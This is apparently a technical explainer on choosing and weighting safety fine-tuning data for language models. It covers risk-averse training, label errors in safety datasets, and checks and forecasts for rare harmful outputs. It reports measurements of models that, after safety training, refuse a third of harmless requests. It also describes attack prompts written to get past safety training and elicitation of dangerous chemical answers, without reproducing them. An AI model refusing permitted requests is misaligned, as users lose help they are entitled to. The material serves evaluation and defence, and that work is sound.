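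Recent experiments show that weighting training responses can change a language model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) fine-tuned models on the same human-written responses, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to those people preferred. In all four settings, the preference weights made the model fit those preferences better but cover the range of human responses less well. Giving preferred responses less weight also reduced coverage, so a developer who adds a penalty for harm to the weights should expect some loss of coverage of ordinary responses.

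Another approach recalculates the weights during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that risk-averse training optimises the average over the worst fraction of responses instead of all of them. If the worst 5% of the example pool included all 299 harmful responses, those responses would carry 6% of the weight. Group-robust training raises the weight of any group, such as a type of harm, whose loss stays high. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a version that also adjusts for group size so that small groups aren't disadvantaged.

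*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its risk-averse methods put more weight on the opposing responses that the model's own response did worst against. A model won a comparison only if its response was both preferred and safer. The table shows win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts, with the standard deviation after each.

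| Training | Random prompts | Prompts with severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 57.2% ± 5.7 |
| Risk-averse (entropic, stronger setting) | 37.1% ± 9.5 | 60.9% ± 4.8 |
| Risk-averse (worst quarter) | 36.8% ± 9.1 | 56.5% ± 5.6 |
| Risk-averse (worst eighth) | 30.8% ± 9.6 | 56.8% ± 5.4 |

The 10-point gain on random prompts is promising, but the results varied widely. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen prompts. On prompts with severe harms, two of the three risk-averse versions did no better than ordinary training. Group-robust training improved results on the harmful prompts but usually trailed the best risk-averse methods by a few points. These experiments did not test a harm that occurs once in thousands of responses.

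These methods don't require choosing how heavily to weight harm, but they respond to high loss whatever its cause. Group-robust training, for example, keeps adding weight to a group whose loss is high only because labellers disagree about how to label it.

### Refusing harmless requests

Heavy emphasis on harm can make a model refuse requests it should answer. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful requests written to get round safety training, and ranked the requests by how often the responses were harmful. They then trained the model on safe responses to the requests that most often drew harmful ones. In some training runs they added an equal number of harmless requests that resembled attacks, with helpful answers.

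| Training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful requests | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on hard harmful requests prevented most attacks, but the model then refused almost a third of plain harmless requests. Adding lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, undid much of this increase in refusals and made the model only slightly less safe. Choosing the hardest requests instead of random ones prevented more attacks but made the model refuse more lookalikes. The method trained the model directly on safe answers, without preference pairs, so the numbers may not carry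 over to DPO.

The balance of the training data seems to matter more than the number of harmful examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, raised the number of harmful starting prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, although these tests used only 34 prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) took requests that two models should refuse and added verified harmless counterparts to the training data. Wrongful refusals of borderline requests fell by 48 and 53 percentage points, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points.

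The example sample already contains some of this balancing data, because about 400 of the flagged responses turned out to be harmless. But at a weight of 2 each, they count for 800 in total, against 10,000 for the harmful flagged responses. Multiplying their weight by 12.5 would make the two totals equal. This helps only if their preference pairs rank a useful answer above a needless refusal.

The wording of the safe response also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that using human-written refusals as the chosen responses inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. Refusals the model wrote itself under a system prompt didn't have these effects. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training only on explanations of why a request is unsafe caused fewer false refusals than training on refusal statements, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048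 examples.

Safety training doesn't always cause over-refusal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models with DPO using only pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. The models refused at most 1.6% of harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. XSTest's prompts only superficially resemble unsafe ones, so they may be easier than harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

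### Relying on a few repeated examples

Giving a response a weight of 50 has much the same effect as repeating it 50 times. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports better results on several mathematics benchmarks after repeating selected training examples. But repetition is riskier when very few examples have large weights, because the model can learn their exact wording instead of the general rule.

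*DataRx* (2026) found a possible case of this in tests that mixed safety data into training on mathematics problems. Adding a little data from the Aegis safety dataset greatly reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The paper suggests that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to them.

In the example, the one or two harmful unflagged responses have the largest weights, at 3,300 each. Capping any single weight at 500 would raise the effective number of labels from about 550 to about 1,540, but the missed harms would then count for only 15% of their intended weight. It would be better to generate and label more responses to similar prompts, so that the weight is spread over more texts.

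### Label errors

Giving extra weight for harm amplifies labelling mistakes as well as correct labels. If a labeller prefers the harmful response in one unflagged pair, 2.9% of the total weight trains the model towards harm. False alarms among the unflagged responses also gain weight, and at the 0.1% error rate considered earlier they would have as much total weight as all the missed harms.

Errors are common in widely used safety data. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge both responses in each pair from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

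| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Much of this comes from what the labels mean, not from careless labelling. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, and the figures imply that both are unsafe in about 82% of pairs. Ranking two unsafe responses can still teach a reward model about severity, but it doesn't teach the model that a safe answer is better than either. A developer who applied a harm cost to every pair with an unsafe response would put most of the added weight on pairs where both are unsafe.

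In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just the less helpful one. For one prompt that asked for a senator's home address, the preferred response agreed to help and the rejected one refused. A developer would want to give extra weight to pairs with exactly one unsafe response, but the table's figures imply that the unsafe response is the preferred one in almost a fifth of them.

Cleaning doesn't remove every error. In a check of 200 model responses, GPT-4o-mini had called 100 safe, but human annotators considered 13 of those unsafe. Judges also disagree with one another. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 450 suspicious HH-RLHF test pairs, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 label errors but three AI judges agreed on only 38.

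Adding more poor-quality safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*'s tests with BeaverTails, another safety dataset, a larger share of safety data had this effect, possibly because the examples were noisy.

Some methods automatically give less weight to pairs that seem mislabelled, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) can lower the weight to zero. This is risky for rare harms if the method identifies mislabelled pairs by how strongly the model's predictions conflict with the labels, because a correctly labelled harm that the model hasn't yet learned looks the same as a mistake. The sample has only about 102 harmful responses, so an expert can check each of their pairs by hand before the developer applies the harm cost.

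## Checking whether a selection lost rare behaviours

A careful selection can still leave out responses that show the harm a developer cares about, because the embedding, the classifier or the estimated harm rates may be wrong. The developer can check for this before labelling, after labelling and after training.

### Planting known harmful responses

The cheapest check is to add known harmful responses to the pool, run the selection rule and count how many it picks. This uses no labels, because the developer already knows which responses are harmful. Suppose a pool of 10,000 includes 50 planted responses and the label budget is 500. A neutral rule, which gives every response the same chance, would on average pick

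$$50 \times \frac{500}{10{,}000} = 2.5$$

A single run can detect only large differences. A neutral rule picks none of the 50 planted responses about 8% of the time and six or more about 4% of the time, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a rule drops harmful responses. If the developer repeats the test in ten pools with different planted responses, a neutral rule picks 25 in total on average, and between 16 and 35 about 95% of the time. A total of five would be strong evidence that the rule drops harmful responses.

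The expected count is higher for a design that oversamples flagged responses. In the earlier design, the developer labels half of the flagged responses and 1.5% of the others. If the classifier flags two thirds of 50 planted responses, the selection should include about 17 of them. A count near five would suggest that the classifier misses far more harm than the developer assumed.

Planting many similar responses at once can make a selection rule look safer than it is. In the painkiller pool, k-medoids drops a group of four dangerous responses but keeps a group of 50. It's better to plant only as many as a real pool might contain and add up the results over many runs.

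The planted responses must also resemble the model's own outputs. If a person or another model wrote them, their style may place them far from everything else in the embedding. K-centre would then pick them for their style, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it picked them because they were harmful. The best candidates are harmful responses that the same model wrote earlier, for example when the developer reworded a request or sampled thousands of responses to it. As a control, the developer can plant harmless responses from the same source. If the rule picks 20 of 50 harmful responses and 19 of 50 harmless ones, harmfulness probably has little effect on which responses it picks.

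Researchers have run similar tests on other kinds of data. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) tests whether a ranking method can find a few unsafe examples added to a harmless training set. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses labelled harmful records to study the opposite problem, in which selection keeps too many harmful records.

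As with the earlier test of an embedding, a good result covers only the kinds of harm that the developer planted.

### Labelling a sample of what the rule left out

The developer can label a random sample of the unselected responses to look for harms that nobody thought to plant. Lawyers use a similar check when they review only some of the documents in a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones "elusion". It describes the field's fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate this share to within 2 percentage points. That margin is far too wide for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 responses, but a sample with no harmful responses gives a much tighter upper limit on the harm's rate.

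Suppose a share *p* of the unselected responses is harmful and the developer labels a random sample of *n* of them. The chance of finding no harmful responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the earlier pool-size formula. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the sample contains no harmful responses, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). The bound is about 1% for a sample of 300 and about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. If the developer left 98,000 responses unselected, these bounds correspond to about 980 and 98 harmful responses. Finding one harmful response in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

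In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no serious complications from keyhole operations. They applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

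The bound holds only if the developer samples individual responses at random. If they instead choose 120 prompts and label 25 responses to each, the 3,000 labels contain less information, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%.

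This check is most useful after selection by a rule such as k-medoids, which gives most responses no chance of being chosen. A developer who selected at random within strata already has a random sample of each stratum.

### Harm that the labeller misses

The rule of three holds only if the labeller recognises every harmful response. If the labeller catches a share *s* of them, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − *sp*)^*n*, and the bound rises to about 3/(*ns*). With 3,000 labels, the bound is 0.1% for a perfect labeller, 0.15% for one who catches two thirds of harmful responses and 0.5% for one who catches a fifth.

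Epidemiologists make the same allowance. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a COVID-19 survey in England, assumes that the test catches 65% of infections. On that assumption, 476 negative tests in an area rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. With a perfect test, they would rule out anything above about 0.8%.

If a labeller cannot detect a behaviour, finding no cases of it puts no upper limit on how often it occurs. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which would suggest a failure rate of at most 3%. People who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. An AI judge often recorded such problems, but the check did not use its notes and failed a conversation only for crashing or breaking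 one of a few fixed rules.

The developer can measure *s* by hiding known harmful responses among those the labeller reads. If the labeller catches 40 of 50, *s* is about 80% and the bound for 3,000 labels is 0.125%. But with only 50 test cases, *s* could be as low as two thirds, so 0.15% is a safer bound. The harmful responses that were not selected may also be subtler than the planted ones, in which case the labeller would miss more of them.

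Labellers shouldn't know which responses the rule selected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if reviewers know or can guess how others coded a document, the estimate may be wrong by any amount. The developer can hide the selection from them by mixing selected, unselected and planted responses in one queue.

When the labeller does report some harm, a standard formula corrects the rate for both kinds of mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to AI judges:

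$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of responses that the labeller calls harmful, *q*₁ is the share of harmful responses they catch and *q*₀ is the share of harmless ones they correctly label harmless. If *q*₁ is 80%, *q*₀ is 99.9% and the labeller reports six harmful responses in 3,000, the corrected rate is 0.125% instead of 0.2%. If the labeller reports none, the formula gives an impossible rate of −0.125%, so the developer has to report an upper bound instead. Dobi and colleagues add that the correction is wrong if the labeller makes more mistakes on high-risk content and the developer measured the error rates on an unrepresentative test set.

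### Comparing the model before and after training

The developer should measure the harmful behaviour itself, on the same prompts, before and after training, because finding a harmful response in the selection doesn't prove that training reduced the harm. Average win rates can hide a change in rare behaviour, just as average accuracy hid failures on minority groups in the classifier experiments.

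The developer also can't tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the selection caused the change. For that, they need a second model trained on the same number of randomly selected labels.

These comparisons require many responses. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. By the same calculation, a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 37,000. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, one set-up had six safety failures in 72 cases and another had one in 72, but this sixfold difference was not statistically significant.

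If a developer finds no harm in 300 responses before training and none in 3,000 afterwards, the rule of three's upper bound on the rate of harm falls from 1% to 0.1% only because the sample is larger. Comparing the two bounds therefore doesn't show whether harm became rarer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can lead to incoherent assessments.

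Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues' work, can reduce the number of responses needed.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A model may produce no harmful responses in a test of 1,000 prompts and still produce some when it receives millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test. The method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Even if every sampled response is safe, some prompts will have a higher probability than others, and the highest values indicate what a larger set of prompts might produce.

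The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. They convert each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*). If *p_n* is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, the assumption gives a straight line:

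$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + d \ln n$$

They estimate *c* and *d* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*. In the table's invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of prompts, *n* | Probability exceeded by one prompt in *n* | −ln *p_n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 |
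| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts divides the last column by 1.5, because the score rises by the same amount each time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. They made each forecast using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts. In the main test, they compared the forecasts with the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires sampling many responses to each prompt.

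The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
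| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method forecast the highest probability to within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude must come partly from some very poor forecasts. It underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any response containing a key piece of dangerous information. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold, though the probabilities were much higher.

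These forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would require more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they couldn't test it.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble those in the test. Attackers may change their prompts when they see what works, and ordinary users may find new uses for a model. Even if the mix of prompts stays the same, a small test can miss a narrow weakness. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. If the test includes none, the ten highest scores come from other kinds of prompt and may give no sign of the weakness.

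### Scoring estimates of rare events

Suppose the true rate of a harm is one in 10,000, and one method estimates one in 1,000 while another estimates one in 100,000. Both are wrong by a factor of ten. The overestimate may waste labels or delay a release, but the underestimate may lead the developer to release a dangerous model or stop labelling the part of the pool that contains the harm.

Common scores handle this badly. Squared error hardly penalises an estimate of zero when the true rate is one in a million, because the difference is tiny. Scores based on logarithms penalise it infinitely, so they can't rank methods that sometimes return zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *x*, the penalty is

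$$q^{\alpha - 2} \int_q^x (t - q)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The penalty is zero only when the estimate is exactly right. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative weight of underestimates and overestimates. The table shows the penalties for a tenfold error, ignoring the small effect of ε.

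| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Use suggested by Parulekar and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | Product safety oversight |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 | Audit for catastrophic risks |

An optional setting gives extra weight to the rarest events.

The choice of α can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimation method with one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate. At α = 1.5, their method was better on two of three models and about equal on the third. At α = 2, the extrapolation method did better because its overestimates were penalised less. A developer should therefore set α before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the value that favours the method they prefer.

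Computing the score requires the true probability, so developers can use it only to compare methods on events they have already measured by brute force. Parulekar and Liu took their events and true probabilities from Wu and Hilton's tests on very small models. Even there, the "true" probability of a one-in-a-billion event came from only about four occurrences, which gives it a typical error of about 48%.
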